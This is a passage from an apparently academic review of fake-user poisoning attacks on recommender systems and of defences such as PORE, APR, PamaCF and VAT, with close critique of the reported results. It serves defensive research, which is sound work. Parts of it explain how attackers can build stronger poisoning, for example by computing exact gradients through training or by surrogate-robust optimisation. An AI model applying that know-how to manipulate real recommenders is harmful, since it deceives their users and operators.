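Xu and colleagues doubt that detectors can distinguish the fake users in newer attacks from real ones. They plotted the user representations that a recommender learned from poisoned MovieLens-1M data and found the fake users scattered among the genuine ones. Their Real-time Vicinal Defense therefore acts when a user asks for recommendations, leaving the data and the original training unchanged. It finds the *k* users whose embeddings are closest to that user's and briefly fine-tunes the model on their data alone. It makes the recommendations with the adjusted model, then restores the original parameters for the next user.

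The defence relies on fake users being rare near any one person. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker adds about 3 per cent fake users, and they use 12 neighbours for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M. If the fake users were spread evenly, about 70 per cent of people would have none among their 12 neighbours, and the extra training would overwrite some of what the model had learned about them from the poisoned data.

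The next table gives target hit ratios for matrix factorisation before and after the defence. Recommendation lists have 50 items, except on Yelp, where they have 500. The influence attack is by Fang, Gong and Liu.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M: before | After | Yelp: before | After | FilmTrust: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.976 | 0.004 | 0.975 | 0.185 | 0.690 | 0.108 |
| AUSH | 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.836 | 0.162 | 0.864 | 0.362 |
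| Influence attack | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.982 | 0.170 | 0.869 | 0.849 |
| Infmix | 1.000 | 0.564 | 0.965 | 0.198 | 0.886 | 0.873 |

The defence works very well on MovieLens-1M, except against Infmix, but barely affects two of the attacks on FilmTrust. The number of neighbours may explain the weak results on FilmTrust, where Xu and colleagues used 650 neighbours although the dataset has only 796 genuine users. That many neighbours would include about 19 of the 24 fake users if they were spread evenly, so the extra training repeats most of the poison. The defence's effect also depends on the type of recommender. Against Infmix on Yelp, it cut the ratio from 1.000 to 0.001 for AutoRec, a neural network that reconstructs a user's ratings, but only to 0.919 for CDAE, a similar network.

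Xu and colleagues also prove that after the extra training, the model's loss on the neighbours' data is within a certain distance of the lowest possible loss. The theorem doesn't rule out fake users among those neighbours. It also assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, but the loss of matrix factorisation isn't convex.

The defence reduces recommendation quality only slightly, and sometimes improves it. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, the share of users whose hidden choice appeared on their list rose under every attack, for example from 0.072 to 0.088 under AUSH. On FilmTrust it fell in most cases, from 0.866 to 0.828 under AUSH. The effect on speed is larger. On Yelp, matrix factorisation took 0.007 seconds to serve a user without the defence and 0.056 with it, while CDAE went from 0.162 to 1.268 seconds. Xu and colleagues call the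 delay negligible for a single user, but a busy site would need roughly eight times the computing power. They suggest storing each user's neighbours and updating them occasionally, which would reduce the time spent searching for neighbours but not the time spent on extra training.

In the experiments, the attacker also knew all the data and the model's parameters, but the seven attacks were existing ones that did not take the defence into account. An adaptive attacker could try to make her accounts the nearest neighbours of the people she wants to reach. An advocate of minimax training would add that the trained model is as fragile as before, so the operator has to run the repair at every visit. But the operator can add the repair to almost any recommender, including one that already has a robust training method. On the smaller MovieLens-100K, a robust version of matrix factorisation had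 already cut AUSH's ratio to 0.025, and the extra training brought it to 0.

### A guarantee against any attack

Detection and neighbourhood training may both fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, set out to end this "cat-and-mouse game" with a recommender whose robustness they can prove. PORE builds on the idea that if fake users are few, a small random sample of users probably contains none of them. It works as follows:

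1. Draw *s* users at random and train an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Let that recommender vote for one item for each user in its sample.
3. Repeat many times, 100,000 in the main experiments.
4. Recommend to each user the ten items with the most votes.

The guarantee for a user *u* has the form

$$\min_{M'\in\mathcal{L}(M,e)}\big|I_u\cap\mathcal{T}(M',u)\big|\ \ge\ r$$

$M$ is the genuine table of ratings, and $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$ contains every table that an attacker could make from it by adding up to *e* fake users with any ratings. $\mathcal{T}(M',u)$ is the list that PORE gives user $u$ when the table is $M'$. $I_u$ is a set of items fixed in advance, such as the user's hidden choices. The formula means that at least *r* of those items are on the list for every table in $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$. If $I_u$ contains the user's hidden choices and *r* is 3 on a list of ten, precision,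 the share of recommended items that the user really chose, can't fall below 0.3.

To find *r*, PORE compares vote shares. Let $p_i$ be the share of samples whose recommender votes for a good item *i*, and $p_j$ the share for a rival *j*. Item *i* is certain to stay ahead of *j* if

$$\underline{p}_i>\overline{p}_j+\sigma,\qquad \sigma=\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

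where *n* is the number of genuine users. The bars mark a cautious low estimate for the good item and a cautious high one for the rival, since nobody can train a recommender on every possible sample. The term $\sigma$ allows for the worst case, in which every sample containing a fake user votes for the rival.

This allowance, $\sigma$, grows quickly with the number of fake users. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, and with samples of 500 each user appears in 8.3 per cent of them, so no item can have a vote share above 0.083. One fake user makes $\sigma$ 0.0075, but ten make it 0.113, so no item can pass the test. PORE considers rivals together. To drive every good item off a list of ten, the attacker must lift ten rivals above them. Each recommender has only one vote, so the attacker has to divide the corrupted votes among ten items, which cuts the allowance to about 0.011. A guarantee that Jia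 and colleagues adapted from classifiers tests rivals one at a time, and on MovieLens-10M a single fake user reduced it to zero.

Even the joint test can guarantee protection against only a limited number of fake users. If every sample containing a user votes for the same good item, then by the formula that item is certain to stay in her top ten against up to 27 fake users. That is less than half a per cent of the users, while the cooperative-training paper's attacks on this dataset used 181. Samples of 100 users would raise the limit to 146, but each recommender would then have to learn from only 100 people's ratings.

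PORE does little harm to recommendation quality when nobody attacks. On MovieLens-1M, precision in the top ten fell from 0.270 to 0.263 for a recommender that compares items, and rose from 0.324 to 0.363 for one trained with BPR. Those runs used samples of 1,000 users, and the same formula gives a maximum of 13 fake users at that size. Jia and colleagues report that quality without an attack was similar at the other sample sizes they tried. The larger drawback is the computation required. An operator can train the 100,000 recommenders in parallel, but on MovieLens-10M Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 because each one took longer. A small number is enough for good recommendations, and the rest tighten the guarantee.

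Of the defences described here, PORE assumes the least about the attacker. She may know the whole system, and each of her accounts may rate the entire catalogue. In MovieLens-100K that is 1,682 films, while a typical user rates 106. Allowing so many ratings needlessly weakens the guarantee, because such an account would be easy to spot. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits how many ratings each fake user may give. Its method randomly deletes both users and individual ratings before each vote, which makes it more likely that no fake ratings survive. The paper reports a stronger guarantee for recommenders than PORE's.

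The value of a guarantee against a few dozen accounts depends on the size of real attacks. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that researchers usually overestimate attackers, and that controlling accounts equal to even 1 per cent of the users would be expensive. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports an attack that increased the exposure of target items with only 0.05 per cent fake users, which would be three accounts on MovieLens-1M. The attack promotes the target through a second item that connects it to the users the attacker wants to reach.

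PORE could cover three fake accounts, but it does not protect against promotion attacks. It guarantees a minimum number of good items on a list, so the guarantee can still hold if nine good items remain and the attacker's film takes the tenth place on every list. The target hit ratio would then be 1. The guarantee therefore addresses sabotage, while most attackers want to promote a product. The calculation also starts from a clean table of ratings, which an operator doesn't have if her data already contains fake accounts. Jia and colleagues name promotion as an open problem, for which they would need an upper limit on the number of genuine users who could be shown the target item.

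## Whether embedding-level training stops poisoning, and what it costs

Perturbing the embeddings during training doesn't require the labelled fake accounts that detectors like PDR learn from, or the thousands of extra models that PORE trains. An operator could use it everywhere if it works against fake accounts and doesn't make the recommendations worse. Researchers have tested both conditions and disagree about the results.

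Zhang and colleagues, in the paper that traces poisoning to shifted embeddings, trained matrix factorisation with and without APR. With no attack, APR raised recall in the top 20 from 11.35 to 13.06 per cent on Gowalla, from 3.76 to 4.09 per cent on Yelp2018, and from 1.20 to 1.22 per cent on MIND, a news-click dataset.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared embedding-level training with their triple defence. On MovieLens-1M under the AUSH attack, it cut the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top 50 from 0.085 to 0.046. Across three datasets, eight attacks and two kinds of target film, it lowered recommendation quality in 47 of 48 comparisons. Most of the losses were small, but on MovieLens-1M the losses under three of the attacks were 42 to 55 per cent.

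Wang and colleagues interpret this as the trade-off seen in image classification, where training on altered pictures usually lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. Zhang and colleagues cite the same work on images but argue that recommenders are an exception, and offer a theory of why.

### A theory with one item

The theory covers a recommender with a single item, which each user either likes (*r* = 1) or dislikes (*r* = −1). Each user's embedding *u* starts as a random draw centred on $r\bar u$, with a fixed vector $\bar u$ and spread σ in each direction. The item's embedding *v* starts as the average of $r\,u$ over all users. The system predicts "like" if the dot product of *u* and *v* is positive. Plain training minimises $-\sum r\langle u,v\rangle$, and adversarial training adds λ times the same loss under the worst perturbation.

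Zhang and colleagues define a user's error as the probability that the system predicts the wrong sign for her, given the randomness in the item's starting embedding. They prove that after some passes of plain training, one adversarial pass leaves a lower error than one more plain pass if

$$\epsilon<\frac{\min(\lVert u\rVert,\lVert\bar u\rVert)}{\eta\lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\bar u\rVert\gg\sigma$$

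where η is the step size. A second theorem extends the result to data with fake users, as long as no number in a fake user's embedding exceeds a fixed limit.

Working out one update shows where the limit on ε comes from. The perturbation that hurts a user most moves the item's embedding directly away from her if she likes it, and towards her if she doesn't. With that perturbation, the adversarial step is

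$$u_{new}=\Big(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big)\,u+\eta(1+\lambda)\,r\,v$$

A plain step gives $u+\eta\,r\,v$. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the user's existing embedding and takes a longer step towards the right answer. Suppose a user likes an item, but the dot product of their embeddings is −0.15, so the model wrongly predicts that she doesn't. Both embeddings have length 1, the item's embedding is held fixed, and η = 0.1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.5. A plain step raises the dot product only to −0.05, so the prediction is still wrong, whereas an adversarial step raises it to about 0.06, which corrects the prediction.

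If ε exceeds $\lVert u\rVert/(\eta\lambda)$, the factor in front of *u* turns negative and the step reverses the user's learned taste. A longer embedding can absorb a larger perturbation before this happens. Two further theorems bound the fall in error from one pass to the next, with and without poison. Both the upper and the lower bound rise with

$$\Psi=\frac{(1+\lambda)\,C}{\lVert u\rVert-\eta\lambda\epsilon}$$

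where *C* is the same for all users in a given pass. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trainer should perturb each user as much as that user can tolerate.

Little of the benefit that the formula predicts comes from the perturbation. With λ = 1, the factor 1 + λ doubles Ψ even when ε is zero, which amounts to ordinary training with a longer step. For a user with an embedding of length 3.7, ε = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried, the perturbation adds only 2.5 per cent. The condition on ε would allow a perturbation of up to 37 for this user, but He and colleagues saw quality collapse when ε rose much above 1.

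The guaranteed improvement is also tiny, because $\bar u$ must be much longer than σ, and the error is then already close to zero. If $\bar u$ is five times σ and there are 101 users, the lower bound on the improvement on clean data is below $10^{-500}$.

The theory also concerns error on ratings the model has trained on, so a lower error means a faster fit to known data. He et al. instead attributed APR's gains on held-out choices to reduced overfitting. The theory gives a reason to match the perturbation to the length of the embedding, but it doesn't explain why recommendations for real users improve. Zhang et al. list the simplified model as a limitation.

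### A separate budget for each user

Their method, Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering (PamaCF), follows APR except that each user gets her own perturbation budget:

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert u\rVert-\overline{\lVert u\rVert}}{\overline{\lVert u\rVert}}\right)$$

Here σ is the function from the BPR loss that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\overline{\lVert u\rVert}$ is the average length of the user embeddings, and ρ is a scale that the operator tunes for all users. If the average length is 4 and ρ is 0.9, a user of length 2 gets a budget of 0.34, a user of length 4 gets 0.45, and a user of length 8 gets 0.66. The trainer recomputes these budgets as the embeddings change. For each BPR triple, the user's budget also limits the perturbation of the two items.

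Zhang and colleagues first tested the idea on five Gowalla users whose embeddings ranged in length from 2.1 to 11.9. Each user's NDCG rose with the size of the perturbation up to a point that differed between users, then fell sharply. In the full experiment, PamaCF reached a recall of 13.48 per cent on Gowalla, compared with 13.06 for APR and 11.35 for plain matrix factorisation. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training in general, and the personal budgets added 0.42 points. Quality and robustness both improved as ρ rose from 0.1, and quality was best between 0.7 and 0.9.

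APR may help less when the plain model is already good. In Chen and colleagues' tests of SharpCF, plain BPR already had a recall of 16.7 per cent on Gowalla, and APR improved it by 7 per cent rather than 15. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, but a weak starting model also leaves more room for extra training to improve it.

### How well the training stopped the attacks

Zhang and colleagues added fake users equal to 1 per cent of the genuine ones, to promote five items that had appeared on nobody's list. Two of the attacks, random and bandwagon, followed simple rules. The other two, DP (which Wang and colleagues call the DL attack) and Rev, optimised the fake profiles. Rev approximately solves the bi-level problem with gradients. The attackers could not see the recommender's design or parameters. The table gives target hit ratios for top-50 lists on Gowalla, in per cent,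 with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Attack | No defence | APR | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 ± 0.030 | 0.201 ± 0.091 | 0.070 ± 0.028 |
| Bandwagon | 0.120 ± 0.027 | 0.184 ± 0.067 | 0.064 ± 0.026 |
| DP | 0.201 ± 0.020 | 0.034 ± 0.021 | 0.021 ± 0.011 |
| Rev | 0.246 ± 0.097 | 0.261 ± 0.063 | 0.079 ± 0.039 |

APR cut the success ratio of the DP attack by more than four fifths, but the ratios for the other three attacks rose. The increases for random and Rev are small compared with the variation between runs and could be chance. The increase for bandwagon is a little more convincing. PamaCF clearly reduced all four ratios.

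APR did better elsewhere. On Yelp2018 it lowered the ratio under all four attacks, for example from 0.153 to 0.098 per cent under Rev. On MIND it helped against bandwagon and DP but raised the ratio under the random attack from 0.032 to 0.083 per cent. Across the eleven tests with matrix factorisation, APR helped in seven and PamaCF in all eleven. With LightGCN on Gowalla, APR helped against every attack. With a neural recommender, it roughly doubled the ratio under Rev, from 0.210 to 0.426 per cent.

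The paper's introduction gives PamaCF's target hit ratio as 44.92 per cent lower on average than that of the best rival in each test, but its results section gives 49.92 per cent. Neither figure matches the average of the individual gains, which is 48.9 per cent for the eleven matrix factorisation tests and 42.7 per cent when the eight tests with the other two recommenders on Gowalla are added. PamaCF still beat the best rival in every one of these tests.

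A bigger problem is that the attacks hardly worked even without a defence. Gowalla has 40,981 items, so a recommender that filled its top-50 lists at random would show any given item to 0.122 per cent of users. Against the undefended model, the random attack used 299 fake accounts to get a target item onto the lists of 0.148 per cent of users, or about 44 people, and the bandwagon attack reached 0.120 per cent. PamaCF cut the random attack's reach to about 21 people. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MovieLens-1M, by contrast, undefended models put unpopular target films on 78 to nearly 100 per cent of lists. The Gowalla results show that PamaCF can suppress attacks that were already close to failing, but an operator can't infer from them that it would stop an attack that reaches most users.

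### Protecting the users whom the model fits best

In *Improving the Shortest Plank*, Zhang and colleagues had already tried personal budgets, choosing them by how well the model fits each user. They trained on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 passes and checked every 30 passes which users were affected, meaning that at least one target item had entered their top 50. Most users were never affected. Almost nobody was affected at all ten checks, and most of those affected at some point changed status several times, so an operator can't draw up a fixed list of people to protect.

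The best clue they found was the user's own training loss, which is low when the model fits that user well. Attacks tie the target item to the histories of genuine users, so a model that has learned a user's history in detail is more likely to have learned this false link too. In their example of two users on poisoned data, the well-fitted user's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the target item's, compared with 0.53 for the poorly fitted user's. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way.

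Vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT) is meant to give well-fitted users larger perturbations. Its printed budget is

$$\epsilon_u=\rho\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar L}{L_u-\bar L}\right)$$

where $L_u$ is the user's loss and $\bar L$ the average. This formula does the reverse of what the paper describes. If the average loss is 0.4, a well-fitted user with a loss of 0.2 gets a budget of 0.12ρ, and a poorly fitted user with a loss of 0.6 gets 0.88ρ. The formula also jumps from almost 0 to almost ρ as the loss crosses the average. The code behind the experiments may use a different sign, so anyone who reimplements VAT should check.

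The paper shows why giving every user the same perturbation budget is a poor compromise. With ε = 0.2, APR preserved the recommendations of a user who was not vulnerable but failed to protect one who was. With ε = 0.7, it protected the vulnerable user but damaged the other user's recommendations. Larger perturbations can also help well-fitted users whom no attack has reached, by correcting overfitting.

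VAT was tested on the same datasets and attacks as PamaCF. Its target hit ratios on Gowalla were 0.121 per cent under the random attack, 0.101 under bandwagon, 0.028 under DP and 0.103 under Rev. Each is lower than the undefended figure but higher than PamaCF's. Recall was 13.42 per cent, close to PamaCF's 13.48. The two papers report identical results for plain matrix factorisation and APR, so together they count as only one experiment showing that APR raises quality on Gowalla.

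The VAT paper also tested a version of the DP attack adapted to the defence. This attack raised the target hit ratio from 0.028 to 0.033 per cent under VAT, and to 0.049 per cent under the best rival defence. Zhang and colleagues describe VAT as performing better against the adaptive attack. Its lead over the rival did grow, but its own hit ratio got worse. They did not adapt Rev, because it depends closely on the recommender's loss function.

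### Rewriting the histories of vulnerable users

VAT leaves the fake clicks in the data, so the model relearns them in every pass. *Robust Recommendation Adversarial Training Based on Self-Purification Data Sanitization* (Long, Chen and Chen, 2026) combines VAT with editing the data during training. After each pass, the trainer takes the top 1 per cent of users by VAT's vulnerability score and replaces their recorded interactions with the items that the current model predicts for them most confidently. The next pass trains on the edited data, with VAT's perturbations.

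Long and colleagues report that their method's target hit ratios were on average 64 per cent below VAT's on Gowalla and Yelp2018. On Gowalla, the ratio fell from 0.028 to 0.006 per cent under DP with matrix factorisation, and from 0.456 to 0.026 under Rev with LightGCN. The method also held up better than VAT when they raised the share of fake users from 1 to 3 per cent.

Like Wang and colleagues' triple defence, this method trains on predictions that may already reflect the poison. Long and colleagues saw this happen when they edited the data without perturbing the embeddings. The random attack's ratio on Gowalla rose to 1.643 per cent, eleven times the undefended figure. Perturbing the embeddings seems to keep the predictions clean enough to train on.

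A simpler explanation may be that the method erases the attack instead of protecting its victims. The trainer edits 1 per cent of users, about 300 on Gowalla, which is also the number of fake accounts. If the model fits the fake accounts especially well, many of the edited users may be fake. Counting the fake accounts among the edited users would settle this and show whether an attacker could escape by making the accounts harder to fit.

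With the editing, recall on clean Gowalla data was 12.75 per cent, below VAT's 13.42 but above the plain model's 11.35. Editing more than about 3 per cent of users pushed quality below the baseline. On clean Yelp2018 data, the reported scores and standard deviations match VAT's published ones to the last digit. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so those figures are poor evidence that the editing doesn't reduce quality there.

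### Fewer different items

Recall and NDCG can rise while a recommender shows everyone more of the same popular items. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) shows how APR can cause this. For each triple, BPR draws the chosen item from the recorded clicks and the other item evenly from the rest of the catalogue. On MovieLens-100K, the most popular fifth of the films received 64.5 per cent of the ratings, so they are the chosen item in about 65 per cent of triples and the other item in roughly 20 per cent. Training therefore pushes them up about three times as often as down, and pushes the remaining films down more often than up.

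In plain BPR, this imbalance fades as the model fits the data. Anelli and colleagues measured the factor 1 − σ(margin), which sets the strength of each update. On Amazon ratings, it fell below 0.01 for more than 85 per cent of triples after a few passes. When they switched to APR, the perturbed margins were small again and the updates resumed. After 100 passes of APR, fewer than 10 per cent of triples had a perturbed factor below 0.1. Popular items therefore kept rising long after plain training would have stopped moving them. Novelty fell on both datasets they tested, as did coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's recommendations.

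Merra, one of the same researchers, measured the effect on larger datasets in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021). On MovieLens-1M, APR raised recall in the top 10 from 0.088 to 0.092 but cut the number of different films on users' lists from 2,247 to 1,486, out of 3,706. On listening records from the music site Last.fm, recall rose from 0.310 to 0.357 and the number of artists recommended fell from 6,220 to 3,847. But when Merra grouped the MovieLens films by popularity, APR raised NDCG in every group, and most in the least popular quarter, from 0.054 to 0.172. So APR recommended fewer obscure films, but more often to the right people.

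Popularity bias could also help an attacker. An average item on Gowalla has 25 clicks. If each of the 299 fake accounts clicks the target, it becomes one of the popular items that APR keeps pushing up. This would fit the higher ratios under the random and bandwagon attacks on Gowalla. But the same reasoning applies to Yelp2018, where APR lowered the ratios under both attacks, so it can explain only part of the pattern.

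### Why the results on quality disagree

MovieLens-1M gives the cleanest comparison, because Merra found that adversarial training improved recommendations there and Wang and colleagues found that it damaged them.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Merra | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Gowalla | MovieLens-1M | MovieLens-1M |
| Share of cells filled | 0.08% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| What the model learns | to rank clicked items above others | to rank clicked items above others | to predict star ratings |
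| Training before perturbation | yes | 1,000 passes | none described; 40 passes in all |
| Perturbation budget | tuned between 0.1 and 1 | 0.5 | at most 0.03 |
| Change in quality | +15% | +4% | +1% to −55% |

Wang and colleagues measured quality under adversarial training only on poisoned data. This can't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues found that APR also raised recall on Gowalla under every attack.

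Sparse data can't be the main reason either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for Recommendation Model via Cross-Domain Distributional Adversarial Training* (2024) warns that adversarial training may be ineffective because users interact with so few items. Yet the largest gains in quality come from Gowalla, the sparsest dataset in the table, and the two studies of MovieLens-1M disagree despite equally dense data. Sparsity may still affect the size of the gain, since a model with little data per user overfits more easily.

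The loss function is the most likely cause. Wang and colleagues' model predicts star ratings, and they keep the version with the smallest squared error. If they also train on squared error, as is usual for ratings, perturbing the embeddings has a different effect from the one it has in BPR. Suppose that the trainer perturbs only the user's embedding, and that the model's error on a rating is *e*. The worst perturbation raises the squared error to

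$$(|e|+\epsilon\lVert h_i\rVert)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the item's embedding. The model can lower the added part by shortening $h_i$, so the training works like a heavier penalty on long embeddings. It can't compensate by lengthening the user's embedding, because the prediction still has to match a fixed rating. In BPR only the difference between two scores matters, so the model can make its embeddings longer, as He and colleagues observed. Adversarial training may therefore push a rating model towards predictions that are too flat to rank films well.

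The attack results on MovieLens-1M fit this explanation. When the target films were chosen at random, embedding-level training was most effective against AUSH and the average attack, but quality fell by more than 40 per cent under both. The model may have recommended the target less because it had learned less about everything. When the target films were unpopular, quality fell just as far under AUSH, but the target hit ratio fell only from 0.981 to 0.964.

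Skipping pre-training could have a similar effect. He and colleagues perturbed the embeddings only after 1,000 ordinary passes, and the theorems of Zhang and colleagues also assume ordinary training first. Wang and colleagues describe perturbing at every step of a 40-pass run, which may have interfered with the model while it was still learning users' basic tastes.

Whether their budget of 0.03 is too small to do much harm depends on what it limits. If it applies to each of the 128 numbers in an embedding, the whole perturbation can be up to 0.34 long. They scaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, which a model can fit with embeddings about one unit long. A perturbation of 0.34 would then be about a third of the embedding's length, compared with about a quarter for a perturbation of 0.9 on a Gowalla user embedding of length 3.7. Zhang and colleagues tuned their budget on held-out genuine choices,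 which favours a budget that improves quality, while Wang and colleagues fixed theirs as a compromise between quality and robustness.

The choice of target items affects only the measured protection, and it does not inflate Zhang and colleagues' results. They promoted items that nobody had been shown, the same kind that embedding-level training failed to protect on MovieLens-1M. Their better results more likely reflect weaker attacks, which used 1 per cent fake users instead of 3 on a catalogue eleven times as large.

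One experiment could separate these causes. A researcher would train matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M with BPR and with squared error, each with and without pre-training. She would test several budgets, set as fractions of the average embedding length so that they are comparable across models. To test sparsity, she would repeat everything with a fifth of each user's ratings, about 33 per person, which is close to Gowalla's average of 34. She would attack every model with the same fake profiles, at 1 and 3 per cent of users, and the same target films, both random and unpopular.

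Two controls matter as much as the main runs. One is plain training with steps 1 + λ times as long, which shows how much of any gain comes from the extra gradient. The other adds random noise of the same length as the perturbation. For each model, the researcher would report recall on clean and poisoned data, the number of different films recommended and the target hit ratio. If quality fell with squared error at every budget and rose with BPR, the loss function would be responsible. A drop only in the runs without pre-training would mean that the training schedule was responsible.

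## Whether the simulated attacker is as strong as a real one

The attacks that PamaCF suppressed on Gowalla hardly worked even without a defence. When an attack fails in an experiment, the defence may have stopped it, or the researcher may have built it badly. A real attacker can keep trying until something works, whereas a researcher usually builds the attack once, using an approximate method and a stand-in model. Each approximation can make the test attack weaker than a real one, and researchers have measured several of these errors separately.

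### Working out which ratings to change

To improve her fake ratings, an attacker needs to know how a small change in each one would alter the recommendations. *Adversarial Recommendation* (Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2018) was an early attempt to learn fake users in this way. Its recommender is called oblivious because it trains on whatever data arrive and does not allow for an attacker. The attacker knows the recommender's model and how it trains. A neural network first produced 64 fake users that resembled real ones, about 1 per cent of all accounts on MovieLens-1M and 6 per cent on MovieLens-100K. The attacker could not compute the effect of each rating directly, so she estimated it by shifting the whole set of fake ratings slightly in a few directions and refitting the recommender after each shift. She kept the changes that helped.

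Every attack aimed to lower a film's score or ranking. The attack lowered one user's predicted score for one film in 68 of 70 trials, and removed a user's top recommendation from the top ten in 53 of 55. It was much less successful at lowering a film's average predicted score among all users who had not rated it. In 29 trials, the average fell by the intended one star in six and did not fall at all in another six. Christakopoulou and Banerjee conclude that fake users cannot move everyone's scores in the same direction at once.

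The simulated attacker may be weak partly because of the method. In these trials it tried only five directions of change, although with 64 users and 1,682 films it had more than 100,000 ratings it could alter. It also refitted the recommender for only five passes after each small change, so it saw only part of the effect.

The recommender, on the other hand, may have been unusually easy to manipulate. When the attacker targeted only the user with the highest predicted score for *The Joy Luck Club*, the predicted scores of the five people most likely to enjoy it fell by 8 on average. Ratings go no higher than 5, so some predictions must have fallen outside the rating scale. Because these experiments combine a weak search with a recommender that seems fragile, their success rates could overstate or understate how well attacks would work on a well-tuned recommender.

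Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argue that earlier optimised attacks followed the wrong gradient. (This Tang is not the one who designed AMR.) With $\hat X$ for the fake data, $\theta^*$ for the parameters after training on it and $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ for a loss that is low when the attack succeeds, the full gradient is

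$$\nabla_{\hat X}\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial \hat X}+\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial \theta^*}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \hat X}$$

The first term is the effect of fake data on predictions when the parameters stay fixed, and the second is their effect through changes to the parameters. Suppose again that a recommender predicts a film's rating as the average of its ratings, and that 100 genuine users and one fake user have rated it. The first term is zero because changing the fake rating does nothing while the average is held fixed. After retraining, each star added to the fake rating raises the average by 1/101 of a star. An attacker who computed only the first term would wrongly conclude that changing her fake rating has no effect.

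Most embedding models behave like this average, because the data affect their predictions only through training. Earlier attackers avoided the problem by choosing surrogates whose first term is not zero, and then dropped the second term. Tang and colleagues include a 2019 paper by Christakopoulou and Banerjee in this criticism. The criticism does not quite fit the 2018 method, which refits the recommender after every small change and so captures part of the second term.

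To compute the second term exactly, the attacker stores the surrogate's parameters at every training step and works backwards through all of them, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of steps. Tang and colleagues tried this on synthetic data with 900 genuine users, 100 fake ones and 300 items, using the same kind of matrix factorisation for the surrogate and the victim. Working back through all 100 steps put the target item on 56.8 per cent of top-10 lists. Working back through only the last 5 per cent of the steps put it on 36.8 per cent, so a researcher who took this shortcut would have measured about two thirds of the attack's effect.

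That is a large error, but the experiment favored the attacker, who controlled a tenth of all accounts and knew the victim's design. With a different surrogate, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each item's clicks, the exact gradient produced a weaker attack than an approximate one. Tang and colleagues suspect that a little noise in the gradient helps the search escape poor solutions, as it does in ordinary training.

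On real data the exact method was too computationally demanding. For Gowalla, with 13,100 users and 131 fake ones, the researchers worked back through only the last tenth of the training steps. The resulting fake users also worked well against other recommenders, and in most cases did much better than fake users from the older shortcut. One test measured the share of users with at least one of five target items in their top 50. When the targets were popular, the attack raised this share from 10.1 to 14.1 per cent for the model it was built on, and from 15.0 to 25.5 per cent for a recommender that compares items directly. When the targets came from the less popular half of the catalogue, the share rose from 0.05 to 1.8 per cent for the model it was built on. The results on real data therefore support using a better approximation, but the benefit of an exact solution was shown only on toy data.

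### Stopping the search after one step

Minimax training has a similar weakness, because APR's simulated attacker takes only one gradient step. In the earlier worked example, that step turned a margin of 0.2 into −0.70. Recomputing the directions for all three embeddings after this shift, then applying new shifts of the same length to the original embeddings, lowers the margin further.

| Search | Margin | Loss |
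|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| One step | −0.70 | 1.11 |
| Two steps | −1.12 | 1.40 |
| Worst possible within the budget | −1.24 | 1.50 |

One step produces only a little over half of the greatest possible rise in the loss. The first step moves some items away from the user's original position and others towards it, without accounting for the user's own shift. The second step corrects this.

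*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* applies this idea to whole recommenders and reports that, at a fixed size, perturbations built over several steps harm recommendations more than one-step perturbations do. He and colleagues obtained the figures that made APR look robust by testing their models with the same kind of one-step perturbation they had trained against. The 2.9 per cent fall in NDCG on Gowalla at ε = 0.5 is therefore a lower limit on the worst damage a perturbation of that size can do.

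More optimization steps bring the simulated attack closer to the true worst case within ε, but they do not determine which ε corresponds to fifty fake accounts.

### Building the attack on the wrong recommender

An attack built on a surrogate can look strong or weak depending on the victim model and dataset the researcher picks. In *Towards Robust Recommendation*, the AUSH attack on MovieLens-1M, with clicks instead of ratings, produced a top-50 target hit ratio of 0.446 for matrix factorisation. For LightGCN it was 0.013, slightly below the 0.016 that LightGCN had with no attack. LightGCN would have looked robust if tested only on this dataset, but on the smaller MovieLens-100K its ratio reached 0.510.

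*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) tries to make fake users that work on recommenders the attacker has never seen. Its argument is that existing attacks overfit the surrogate, in the way that a model can overfit its training data. Instead of optimising the fake users against the trained surrogate, the attacker optimises them against the nearby model on which they work worst:

$$\min_{\mathcal{D}_M}\ \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{atk}(\theta^*+\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{rec}(\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_M;\theta)$$

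Here a low attack loss means a successful attack. The constraint trains the surrogate on genuine and fake data. The maximum then shifts the surrogate's parameters by at most ε in the direction that hurts the attack most, and the outer minimum adjusts the fake data $\mathcal{D}_M$ so that the attack still works after the shift. APR similarly perturbs embeddings during training, but its goal is to make the recommender's rankings survive the change. Both approximate the maximum with a single gradient step.

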